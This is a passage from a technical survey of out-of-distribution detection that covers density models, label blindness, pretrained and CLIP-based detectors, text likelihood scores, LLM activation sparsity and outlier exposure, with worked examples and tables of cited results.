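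A random ID value $X$ gets a more familiar score than a random OOD value $Y$ when $(X - \mu)^2 < (Y - \mu)^2$, or equivalently when

$$(Y - X)(Y + X - 2\mu) > 0$$

The two factors are independent and normally distributed with variance 2, and their means are 2 and $2 - 2\mu$. The product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative, so

$$\text{AUROC} = ab + (1 - a)(1 - b), \qquad a = \Phi(\sqrt{2}), \quad b = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,(1 - \mu)\big)$$

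where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $t$. This gives:

| Centre of the model, $\mu$ | AUROC |
|---|---|
| towards $-\infty$ | 0.921 |
| −1 | 0.919 |
| 0 (the true ID density) | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.145 |

The true density does worse because it ranks −3 and 3 as equally unfamiliar, although only 3 is likely to be OOD. As $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the ID data worse, but its ranking approaches "lower is more familiar". The likelihood ratio gives this same ranking, so no score can do better than 0.921.

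A bad fit to the ID data doesn't by itself make a model good at detection. The models centred on −1 and 1 fit the ID data equally badly, but one is a nearly ideal detector and the other is no better than chance. Which one is better depends only on the OOD data.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with images. They treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it, and trained a second Glow on those for only 50 epochs. The second model fitted new samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected photographs of celebrities better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

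Li and colleagues report three further experiments with real data:

- They fitted one bell-shaped cloud per class to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, which is the density model behind Mahalanobis distance. As they replaced the measured covariance step by step with the identity matrix, the fit got worse and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.
- They trained RealNVP, another normalizing flow, in several sizes on celebrity faces and tested it on CIFAR-10. The models with the worst fit detected poorly, but beyond some point a better fit lowered the AUROC.
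- They scored pictures with a diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet to remove added noise, by how badly it removed the noise. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist's wildlife and failed completely on textures. The model could often restore noisy textures accurately without ever having trained on them.

The first experiment is weak evidence about training without labels, because both the features and the class means came from labels. The other two are better evidence, and the texture results suggest why a density can mislead. A model can predict pixels well from local patterns that many kinds of picture share, whatever the picture shows.

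### The choice of coordinates

A density also depends on how the data are represented. In the one-dimensional example, replacing $x$ with $z = \Phi(x)$ loses no information, since each $z$ corresponds to exactly one $x$. But the ID values are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the exact density is 1 everywhere and its AUROC drops from 0.855 to 0.5.

The change of coordinates doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, because it rescales both densities by the same factor. At $x = 2$, the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density is $0.399/0.054 \approx 7.39$ in the original coordinates and $7.39/1 = 7.39$ in the new ones.

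Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that an invertible change of coordinates can make the exact density rank inputs in practically any order. Such a change can even swap the densities of a chosen familiar input and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They argue that, given unlimited data, whether an object is judged anomalous shouldn't depend on the format of its picture, as it does when the judgment is based on density. A ratio of two densities avoids this dependence, but it requires specifying a second distribution, which amounts to an explicit guess about the anomalies.

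Zhang and colleagues reply that an input the training distribution can never produce has a density of zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes every density positive. This is correct but seems like a technicality. With very slight noise, an image of a house number would still have a tiny density in ordinary pixel coordinates, and only an extreme change of coordinates would stop the density from showing that the image is unfamiliar. The theorem is a greater concern for OOD inputs that resemble the training data, because moderately stretching the coordinates can change which inputs have the higher density.

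A related difficulty is deciding how much detail a density should describe. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate density makes every dog look more unfamiliar than every cat. But only the coarser categories matter for detecting other animals. Class labels indicate which categories matter, so a method that doesn't use labels has to get that information elsewhere.

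### Label blindness

Self-supervised encoders learn features from a training task that needs no labels. SimCLR, a widely used method, makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the encoder to give the two versions similar features and different pictures dissimilar ones. Another method trains the network to predict how far a picture has been rotated. Whether the resulting features help to detect a new class depends on whether the task required the encoder to learn what distinguishes that class.

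Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, turn this into a theorem. It mirrors the domain feature collapse theorem, with the self-supervised task in the place of the labels. A picture consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The task's answer $y_s$ depends only on $x_1$, and the class label depends only on $x_2$. A minimal sufficient representation $z$ for the task then satisfies

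$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

and therefore contains no information about the class. They call this label blindness.

Suppose a set of portraits shows four equally common people, each equally often happy, sad or angry, and the task is to recognise the person. The minimal representation records 2 bits, enough to identify the person, and nothing about the expression. If the designer trains only on happy and sad faces and tests on angry ones, the theorem's corollary predicts that the features will be the same, because choosing the training pictures by expression leaves the mix of people unchanged.

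However, the corollary has the same gap as the domain feature collapse theorem, because minimality constrains the encoder only on the training pictures. An encoder could ignore the difference between happy and sad faces and still respond to angry ones, so failure is likely but not guaranteed in the strict sense Yang and colleagues intend.

Exact independence is also rare. An expression can help to match two crops of the same photograph, for instance. Yang and colleagues therefore extend the result with Fano's inequality. For $K$ possible labels, the error rate $e$ of any guess at the label $y$ satisfies

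$$-e \log_2 e - (1 - e)\log_2(1 - e) + e \log_2(K - 1) \ge H(y) - I(z; y)$$

If seven expressions are equally common and the features carry 0.1 bits of information about which one is present, at least 71% of guesses from those features will be wrong, compared with 86% for blind guessing. Whether an expression is new depends only on which expression it is, so the features also carry at most 0.1 bits about whether it is new.

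Yang and colleagues conclude that no self-supervised detector can work for all labels, since any representation that compresses its input loses the information needed for some label. This is also true of representations learned from labels, and the lost label may be one that nobody cares about, such as whether a particular pixel has an even value. How much this limits self-supervised detectors in practice depends on how often the training tasks people use discard information about the classes they want to distinguish.

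### Holding out classes from the same dataset

To measure this, Yang and colleagues built the adjacent OOD benchmark. They withheld a random quarter of a dataset's classes, trained on the rest, and tested how well the detector could tell the two groups apart, repeating this for three random splits. Because both groups come from the same dataset, familiar and unfamiliar pictures differ in little except their class. They chose datasets whose classes look alike: seven facial expressions, 196 models of car and 101 dishes. In the facial expression dataset, the same person may even appear in both groups with a different expression.

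The supervised and self-supervised networks were all ResNet-50s. One further method used a diffusion model to repaint hidden patches of a picture and measured how far the result differed from the original. Another, CLIPN, builds on a model pretrained on pictures with captions and needs only the names of the familiar classes. The AUROCs were:

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, MSP | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
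| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbour | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion repainting | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, MSP | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 |

The methods trained only on unlabelled pictures from the dataset perform close to chance on faces and cars. A SimCLR network's sensitivity map for a face showed no strong response around the mouth or eyebrows, which is consistent with the theorem.

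CLIPN beats the supervised network on cars and food but not on faces. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the captions in its pretraining data. Pictures whose captions name a car's make mostly show that car, but pictures captioned "angry" often show something other than a face, such as a fist. The captions therefore acted as a kind of label, and some of them named the withheld classes.

Detection was useless with the self-supervised networks and still poor with the supervised one, where MSP had an FPR@95 between 81% and 89% on the three datasets. The networks also differed in detection method as well as training, since the supervised network used MSP and the self-supervised ones used distances. Running nearest-neighbour detection on the supervised features would have shown how much of the difference comes from the labels.

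The gap between SimCLR and supervised training narrows when classes look less alike. With a quarter of CIFAR-10's classes withheld, SimCLR with nearest-neighbour detection had an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.853 for a supervised classifier using maximum softmax probability (MSP). This is presumably because recognising two crops of a truck as the same picture requires many of the features that distinguish trucks from frogs.

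SimCLR trained on faces separated them from CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 0.997, although it could hardly tell a new expression from a familiar one. The main reply to the label blindness argument is that self-supervised detectors often match or beat a supervised baseline on standard benchmarks, where the OOD pictures come from other datasets. Yang and colleagues accept this, and say that such methods are suitable where the only likely OOD inputs are of this kind, or where missing a new class does no harm. For example, a system that only has to notice whether a patient has any disease can safely treat a new disease like a familiar one. If the system has to name the disease, the risk of missing a new one is hard to exclude, because a dataset compiled today cannot include diseases discovered later.

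### When labels help

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, derive conditions under which labels should make the most difference. They represent the training pictures as a network. Without labels, two pictures are strongly linked if they are likely to be altered versions of the same original. Labels add links between all pictures of the same class. An encoder trained with a suitable contrastive loss, related to SimCLR's, in effect places strongly linked pictures close together. In the theory, an OOD picture's position depends on its links with the training pictures.

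A model might be trained on two breeds of cat and then shown a third, similar breed as an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Without labels, all three breeds are loosely linked and their features mix. Labels pull the features of each familiar breed together, which makes the new breed easier to distinguish. Dogs have few links to any of the cats, so their features stay separate with or without labels.

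The theorem compares how well a linear oracle detector can do with and without labels. Write $A$ for the matrix of links among the $N$ training pictures without labels, $B$ for the links between OOD and training pictures, $q$ for the links between training pictures and the labelled classes, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ for the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Under some technical conditions, the benefit of labels is at least a constant times

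$$\big[\, 1 + \lVert B \rVert^2 \, (2N^2 - \lVert A \rVert^2) \,\big] \, \lVert q \rVert^2$$

The term in round brackets is always positive, so the guaranteed benefit grows with $\lVert B \rVert^2$. Labels should therefore help most with near OOD.

The guaranteed "benefit" is only a reduction in an upper limit on the oracle's error, so the error itself need not fall by the same amount, or at all. The expression is also positive for every kind of OOD data, so the theory cannot account for cases where labels make detection worse. One reason is that the theory places an OOD image with no links to the training data at zero, away from the familiar clusters, whereas a real encoder that has learned to ignore colour may place a colour photograph among the X-rays.

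Du and colleagues tested this in practice by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with and without labels. They first trained the oracle on part of each OOD set and tested it on the rest. Labels raised its AUROC from 0.859 to 0.890 on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set. On house numbers, its AUROC was above 0.999 with or without labels. In a more realistic test, they trained the linear detector on a collection of random images and tested it on the other sets. Labels then added 12.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 6 on far OOD.

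The second comparison gives a different result when measured by FPR@95. Training with labels lowered FPR@95 by only 3 points on CIFAR-10, from 95% to 91%, but by 7 to 12 points on four of the five far-OOD sets. At the threshold an operator would normally use, labels therefore helped more with far-OOD than near-OOD inputs, and the near-OOD detector remained almost useless.

These results also don't show that ordinary supervised training beats self-supervision. The loss that Du and colleagues used with labels still contains the self-supervised part, which rewards the encoder for telling individual pictures apart even within a class. Cross-entropy has no such term. Training with both parts encourages the encoder to keep the differences between classes as well as other differences between pictures, so it won't necessarily miss what an encoder trained with either objective alone would miss. Yang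 and colleagues recommend a similar combination and suggest that a small number of labels might be enough to avoid label blindness, though how many is still unknown.

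## Why pretrained models are not ready-made detectors

Developers often start from a model pretrained on a much larger and more varied dataset than their own. They either freeze its encoder and use the features unchanged, or fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own task. An encoder that has learned to distinguish thousands of kinds of images should have many features that training on a narrow dataset does not encourage, and those features might reveal when an input is unfamiliar.

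A working detector needs more than good features. It may also need calibrated probabilities on familiar data, a score that ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, and a threshold that still works after deployment. A model can have any one of these without the others.

### Calibration, ranking and thresholds

Temperature scaling is a common way to calibrate a trained classifier. It divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature, which the designer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on ID data. In a two-class model whose logits differ by $d$, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) becomes

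$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose the classifier is right about 88% of the time, but typical ID pictures have $d = 4$ and so an MSP of 0.982. With $T = 2$, their MSP falls to 0.881, which is close to the classifier's accuracy. The MSP of an OOD picture with $d = 6$ falls from 0.998 to 0.953, so it still looks more familiar than the typical ID picture. The MSP rises with $d$ at every temperature, so scaling never changes the order of two inputs or the AUROC.

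With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how MSP ranks inputs. Logits of (2, 0, 0) and (10, 8.8, 0) give MSPs of 0.79 and 0.77 at $T = 1$, but 0.58 and 0.64 at $T = 2$. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC, and the temperature that best calibrates the model on ID data may not work well for detection.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee a reliable threshold either. Suppose ID scores follow a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 8.36 accepts 95% of them. If a new camera lowers the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures by 1, the AUROC stays the same, but the detector flags 26% of familiar pictures instead of 5%.

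### What broad pretraining adds

The earlier two-input classifier lost its sensitivity to $x_2$ because $x_2$ was 0 in all its training data. If $x_2$ varies in the pretraining data and helps with some task there, pretraining gives its weight $w_2$ a sizeable value, say 0.5. Freezing the encoder preserves that value. Fine-tuning on data where $x_2$ is always 0 lets weight decay shrink it, but slowly. With the learning rate and weight decay from the earlier example, $w_2$ would still be 0.30 after 10,000 steps.

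Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed how much pretraining could help with near OOD. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data, a task on which the best earlier AUROC was about 0.85. All the models below except one had learned from the labels of ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet:

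| Pretrained model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 0.888 | 0.813 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| ResNet-50 and transformer hybrid | 91.7% | 0.962 | 0.921 |

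Broad pretraining alone was not enough, since the ResNet-50 did worse than the earlier record. The wide ResNet-101 and the hybrid are almost equally accurate, but their AUROCs differ by 0.06, so architecture matters. Pretraining with labels also seems to help. The early-stopped transformer is about as accurate as the one pretrained without labels, but its AUROC is 0.04 higher.

Fort and colleagues found a similar benefit outside images. They pretrained a transformer to fill in masked letters of bacterial DNA, then fine-tuned it to recognise ten classes of bacteria. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for detecting classes discovered later was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for a convolutional network without pretraining. The pretraining data included unlabelled sequences from some bacteria outside the ten classes, but not from the classes in the final test.

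A difficulty with this whole approach is that inputs can be new to the classifier without being new to the encoder. ImageNet-21k contains plenty of dogs, trucks and frogs, so the CIFAR-10 pictures in the experiment above showed objects that most of the encoders had already learned to recognise. Li and colleagues saw the effect of such overlap when they compared 54 ImageNet models from nine architectures and six pretraining set-ups. Below about 75% accuracy, the AUROC of MSP rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above that level it varied more, and it jumped with hardly any change in accuracy for the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is also the source of the ImageNet-OOD test pictures.

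Even very broad pretraining leaves many near-OOD inputs undetected. In the same paper, MSP accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2. With the maximum logit, the figures were 80% and 45%.

### Frozen and fine-tuned features

The studies of single-domain datasets by Yang and colleagues show what fine-tuning gains and loses. They used a small version of DINOv2, both frozen and fine-tuned on datasets such as tissue slides and satellite pictures. The OOD inputs were either pictures from other domains or withheld classes from the same domain. The percentages below are the shares of familiar pictures that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD pictures, with AUROCs in brackets:

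| Study and score | Encoder | Other domains | Unseen classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, nearest neighbour | Frozen | 0.9% (0.996) | 79.7% (0.651) |
| 2025, nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned | 25.4% (0.910) | 61.9% (0.758) |
| 2026, Mahalanobis | Frozen | 1.1% (0.996) | 81.2% (0.623) |
| 2026, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned | 22.3% (0.914) | 68.3% (0.727) |
| 2026, MSP | Fine-tuned | 52.5% (0.765) | 73.0% (0.714) |

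The frozen encoder detects images that aren't tissue slides almost perfectly, but it detects new tissue types poorly. Fine-tuning makes it much worse at the first task and somewhat better at the second. Yang and colleagues (2026) report that the effective rank of the features falls during fine-tuning while the false-alarm rate tends to rise. They conclude that supervised training on a single domain brings back the collapse even when the starting features are rich.

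The results for individual datasets fit that explanation less well. With fine-tuned DINOv2 and Mahalanobis distance, the false-alarm rate for other domains was 0.06% on Colon and 0.16% on Tissue, about as good as with the frozen encoder. It was 37% on Food, 48% on Yoga and 60% on Rock. Rock was also harder than Tissue for the ResNet-50 networks, although Rock's features had hardly collapsed. If the same holds for DINOv2, lost rank can't be the main reason that fine-tuning hurts detection.

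The benefit of fine-tuning for unseen classes is also uneven. Fine-tuning cut the false-alarm rate from 100% to 37% on Colon and from 65% to 37% on EuroSAT, but the average improvement on the other six datasets was only about 2 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues attribute the frozen encoder's failure on unseen classes to features that carry no class structure, much as the label blindness theorem would suggest. But the choice of score explains some of the failure. On Colon, Mahalanobis distance had a false-alarm rate of 100%, while nearest-neighbour distance from the same frozen model had a rate of 67% in the 2025 study. That is still poor, but it means the features of familiar and withheld tissue types differ somewhat. An oracle detector trained on the withheld classes would show how much more signal the features contain, as the linear oracle did for the largest DINOv2 on ImageNet-OOD.

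DINOv2's near-perfect results on other domains may simply reflect similar pictures it saw in pretraining. To check, Yang and colleagues tested chest X-rays against Colon, assuming both were new to DINOv2, and the frozen encoder had a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. But this test wasn't demanding. Even a fine-tuned ResNet-50 with plain MSP had a rate of 3.3% on the same pair, compared with 96% when the OOD pictures were textures.

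Frozen features can also rank inputs well but give a bad threshold. Yang and colleagues set a threshold on nearest-neighbour distance that accepted 99% of the training pictures. It was about 0.47 for Colon but often about 1.78 for Rock, whose training set includes odd pictures, such as one of a marble countertop. On Rock, the frozen distances had a false-alarm rate of 6.6% for other domains when judged by ranking alone. A detector that used the threshold as a first filter, followed by a fine-tuned network, had a rate of 52.5%. Accepting 98% of the training pictures instead of 99% reduced this to 27.9%, so a few odd pictures caused much of the error.

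Fort and colleagues also found that fine-tuning improved detection of unseen classes. In their plots of one CIFAR-10 class and two CIFAR-100 classes, a pretrained transformer already separated the classes before fine-tuning, but its Mahalanobis scores separated the new class well from the familiar ones only afterward. The 2026 paper cites this study as evidence that fine-tuning can weaken detection, but the study's near-OOD results show the reverse.

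### Naming the known classes with CLIP

A frozen encoder has no information about which differences matter to the user. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, lets the user specify those differences in words.

CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture $x$, one compares its vector $v(x)$ with the vector $t_i$ of each class name and applies a softmax to the similarities:

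$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{\,t_i^\top v(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\,t_j^\top v(x)/T}}$$

The class names thus define the task without any training pictures. With a list of dog breeds, the comparison depends on the differences between breeds, which mostly don't matter when the names are "dog" and "cat". The highest probability can then serve as a detection score, as the MSP does for an ordinary classifier.

It has the same weakness, because the probabilities of the known names always add up to one. Suppose the only known names are "cat" and "dog", and a picture of an airplane has scaled similarities of 20 to "cat" and 17 to "dog". The probability of "cat" is then 0.95, even though neither name fits. If "airplane" is added to the names, with a similarity of 26, the combined probability of "cat" and "dog" falls to 0.003.

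Fort and colleagues tested both versions. Using only the names of the known classes, they took the highest probability as the score. When they added names for the OOD inputs, they used the total probability of the known names. The AUROCs were:

| Known classes | OOD pictures | Known names only | With OOD names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.695 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
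| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.931 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.969 | 0.9995 |

Adding the single word "number" was enough to detect house numbers. When the known classes came from CIFAR-100, using only their names gave a much lower AUROC than fine-tuned transformers achieved on the same near-OOD task. One likely reason is that CIFAR-100 includes "pickup truck", which fits many of CIFAR-10's trucks quite well. Adding the right names solves most of this problem, but the designer has to guess which unfamiliar inputs will appear. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the added names roughly describe the OOD distribution, which ID data can't do.

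The earlier results for CLIPN, a CLIP variant scored by MSP, suggested that CLIP also depends on how people use the class names in captions. Yang and colleagues also tried two scores designed for CLIPN, and whether these outperformed MSP depended heavily on the dataset. One of them, agree-to-differ, raised the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.811 on cars and from 0.805 to 0.849 on food, but lowered it from 0.587 to 0.442 on facial expressions. Its FPR@95 was 57% on cars and 54% on food, far below the supervised network's 89% and 81%, but 97.5% on facial expressions.

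The score that worked best on cars and food did worse than chance on faces, and a designer without OOD examples would have had no obvious way to predict this. The evidence comes from one model on three datasets, so other CLIP-based detectors may behave differently.

### Likelihood and confidence on text

A pretrained language model can provide either a classifier's confidence or a likelihood, the probability it assigns to the text itself. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) found that the better choice depends on how the text differs from the training data.

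They divide the features of a text into semantic features $\phi_s(x)$, which are related to the label, and background features $\phi_b(x)$, which are not. In a classifier of positive and negative reviews, "beautifully" is a semantic feature, while "movie" and "book" are background features. If the two kinds are independent and the background is the same for every label, then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\, p(y)$$

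The background features have dropped out, so they don't affect an ideal classifier's confidence. A likelihood depends on both kinds of feature, so it also changes with background variation unrelated to the change one wants to detect.

To compare the two, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, as a classifier and GPT-2, a model of similar size that predicts the next word, as a density model. The likelihood score is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), because the probability of a whole text depends strongly on its length. These are some of the 14 pairs of datasets, with AUROCs for both scores:

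| Training data | New data | Likelihood | MSP | Accuracy, training → new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.987 | 0.575 | 93.8% → 94.4% |
| Image captions (SNLI) | Mixed genres (MNLI) | 0.967 | 0.756 | 90.1% → 77.9% |
| Mixed genres (MNLI) | Image captions (SNLI) | 0.757 | 0.561 | 84.8% → 80.4% |
| Mixed genres (MNLI) | Another inference dataset (RTE) | 0.680 | 0.765 | 84.8% → 76.5% |
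| Five news topics | 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | – |
| Four encyclopedia classes | Ten other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | – |

Likelihood did better on 11 of the 12 pairs where mainly the background changed. MSP did better on both pairs with new classes, but two pairs are little evidence. On the news topics, an oracle trained on word counts from both groups scored 0.720, lower than MSP, so again an oracle did worse than the best available detector.

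The Yelp result shows that calibration and detection can conflict. If a classifier is calibrated on both film and business reviews, its average confidence on each equals its accuracy there, so the averages would be 0.938 and 0.944. When the classifier labels the new reviews correctly and with suitable confidence, there is little difference in confidence for MSP to detect, even though every business review is from a different source.

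This may also explain part of BART's chance-level result on SNLI. BART had been trained on MNLI, and RoBERTa lost only 4.4 percentage points of accuracy on the same pair of datasets. Li and colleagues also tested BART on QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles. They report an FPR@95 above 92% in their text but 83% to 88% in their table. By either figure, detection based on BART's confidence missed most of the new inputs.

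Likelihood can also fail to reveal that a text is unfamiliar. Arora and colleagues found that repetition raises a text's probability so much that language models can easily rate repetitive OOD text as likely, much as density models of images do with simple pictures of house numbers. A larger model doesn't remove the problem. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.014 for the raw likelihood of the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama-7B when newsgroup posts are ID and short news items are OOD. A likelihood ratio reached 1.000 on the same task.

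Length probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a 200-token post an average log-probability of −3 per token and a 10-token headline −4. The totals are −600 and −40, so the headline looks far more familiar. The pretrained model, before fine-tuning, gives averages of −3.5 and −3.8. Subtracting its totals from the fine-tuned model's gives 100 for the post and −2 for the headline, which correctly ranks the post as more familiar. The pretrained model stands in for the unknown OOD distribution.

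### Fine-tuning a text encoder

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) had already found that pretrained transformers detect unfamiliar text "surprisingly well". Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, asked whether they need fine-tuning at all. They measured distances between RoBERTa's features with the encoder either frozen or fine-tuned on the ID data. With Mahalanobis distance, FPR@95 was:

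| ID data | OOD data | Frozen | Fine-tuned with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0% | 28.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| Some news topics | Other news topics | 93.9% | 46.7% |

This is the same trade-off as in the image experiments. Uppaal and colleagues explain that the pretrained encoder puts each kind of text in its own cluster, so a detector can easily identify other kinds of text, but all news topics share one cluster. Fine-tuning splits that cluster by topic. Other kinds of text then end up between the topic clusters, closer to the familiar texts than before.

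Some of the frozen encoder's perfect results may be less impressive than they look, because a newsgroup post differs from a pair of test sentences in length and layout as well as content. The film reviews are a better test because the subject and labels stay the same, although IMDB's reviews are also longer.

Distance-based detection got worse during fine-tuning with every objective tested, while classification accuracy rose. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early as a compromise. But stopping too early would be a mistake for detecting new topics, because the frozen encoder is the worst choice for that task.

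### Activations in large language models

What counts as OOD is harder to define for a large language model, because its training data may cover much of the web. Uppaal and colleagues defined in-distribution data by the task's dataset, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. Recent studies of large models instead examine whether internal activations differ when the content was rare in or absent from the training data.

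*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that the last hidden layer becomes sparser, with fewer dimensions carrying most of the activity, as inputs move further from familiar data. It proposes that training gradually recruits more dimensions for common patterns and has not finished doing so for rare ones. This resembles the familiarity hypothesis for image classifiers, in which novel objects activate fewer features.

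*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) looks for a similar signal in a family of Polish language models when a question concerns an unfamiliar person or thing. One of its measures is the inverse participation ratio, which for activations $a_i$ is usually

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i a_i^4}{\big(\sum_i a_i^2\big)^2}$$

The activations (1, 1, 1, 1) have a ratio of 0.25 and (2, 0, 0, 0) have a ratio of 1, although both vectors have the same length. The measure needs no labels and only one pass through the model. The paper also warns that most of a language model's units have little effect on any given token, whether or not the model can answer correctly. A detector therefore has to identify a change in sparsity in activity that is already sparse.

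The same paper treats familiarity with an entity and factual reliability as separate properties. A language model can give a wrong date for a famous person, and a measure of familiarity would not be expected to flag the error.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It links familiarity to how stably a model internally represents true and false statements. To check whether wording explains this link, it also compares word-pair frequencies, distances between activations and next-token probabilities.

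An association between activations and familiarity does not establish that the activations can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. Anyone using sparsity as a detection score would also need to know how often it flags familiar inputs that are long, difficult or oddly phrased, and whether one threshold works across subjects and languages. Even if the activations contain a signal, the model's stated confidence may not reflect it. The model generates that statement as text, and a difference in a hidden layer can disappear before it affects the words, just as a classifier's last layer can suppress a difference in its features.

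## Training on examples of outliers

In the CLIP experiments, naming the unfamiliar classes helped because it gave the detector a rough indication of what unfamiliar inputs to expect. A designer can provide similar help during training by adding pictures that belong to none of the classifier's classes. These auxiliary outliers don't need to match the inputs the system will receive after deployment. Designers hope that a network trained to make low-confidence predictions on scenery and furniture will also do so on things it has never seen.

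Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich named this approach outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), and reported that what the network learns carries over to new kinds of outlier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that they applied it to density models and language models as well as image classifiers.

### The ideal solution

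For a classifier with $K$ classes, the outlier exposure loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + a \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_\theta(k \mid x)\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the training pictures. The second term, weighted by $a$, is smallest when the network gives every class equal probability for each auxiliary outlier.

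Write $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ for the densities of the training pictures and the auxiliary outliers. The terms that involve a single input $x$ add up to

$$-\sum_k \Big[ p_{\text{in}}(x) \, p(k \mid x) + \frac{a \, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K} \Big] \log p_\theta(k \mid x)$$

A sum of this form is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights in square brackets. The weights add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x) + a\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$, so the ideal output is

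$$p^*(k \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x) \, p(k \mid x) + a \, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + a \, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

With outliers in training, the classifier's ideal output depends on the densities of both the known data and the outliers, which don't appear in the ideal output under ordinary cross-entropy. But it still also depends on $p(k \mid x)$, which reflects uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to.

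Suppose $K = 10$ and $a = 1$. One input has an unambiguous label but is equally likely to be a training picture or an outlier, so its top probability is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$. A second input is certainly a training picture, but its label is equally likely to be either of two classes, so its top probability is $0.50$. MSP therefore ranks the second input as more unfamiliar, even though it is the one that is certainly a training picture. Label uncertainty affects the score even for a network that has minimized a loss designed for detection.

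### An extra class

Another option is to give the classifier one more class, "none of these", and train it to put the outliers there. With the same weighting, the ideal probability of the extra class is

$$p^*(K+1 \mid x) = \frac{a \, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + a \, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

This depends only on the ratio of the two densities. One minus this probability is $r(x)$, the probability that the input is a training picture. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare it with two other scores, the top probability among the known classes in the same network and the MSP of outlier exposure. Ideally, the three are

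$$r(x), \qquad r(x) \max_k p(k \mid x), \qquad r(x)\Big[\max_k p(k \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}$$

For ten classes they give:

| Input | $r(x)$ | Top known class, with an extra class | MSP, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear label, 50% likely to be an outlier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Certainly ID, split between two classes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Certainly ID, all ten classes equally likely | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
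| Certainly an outlier | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

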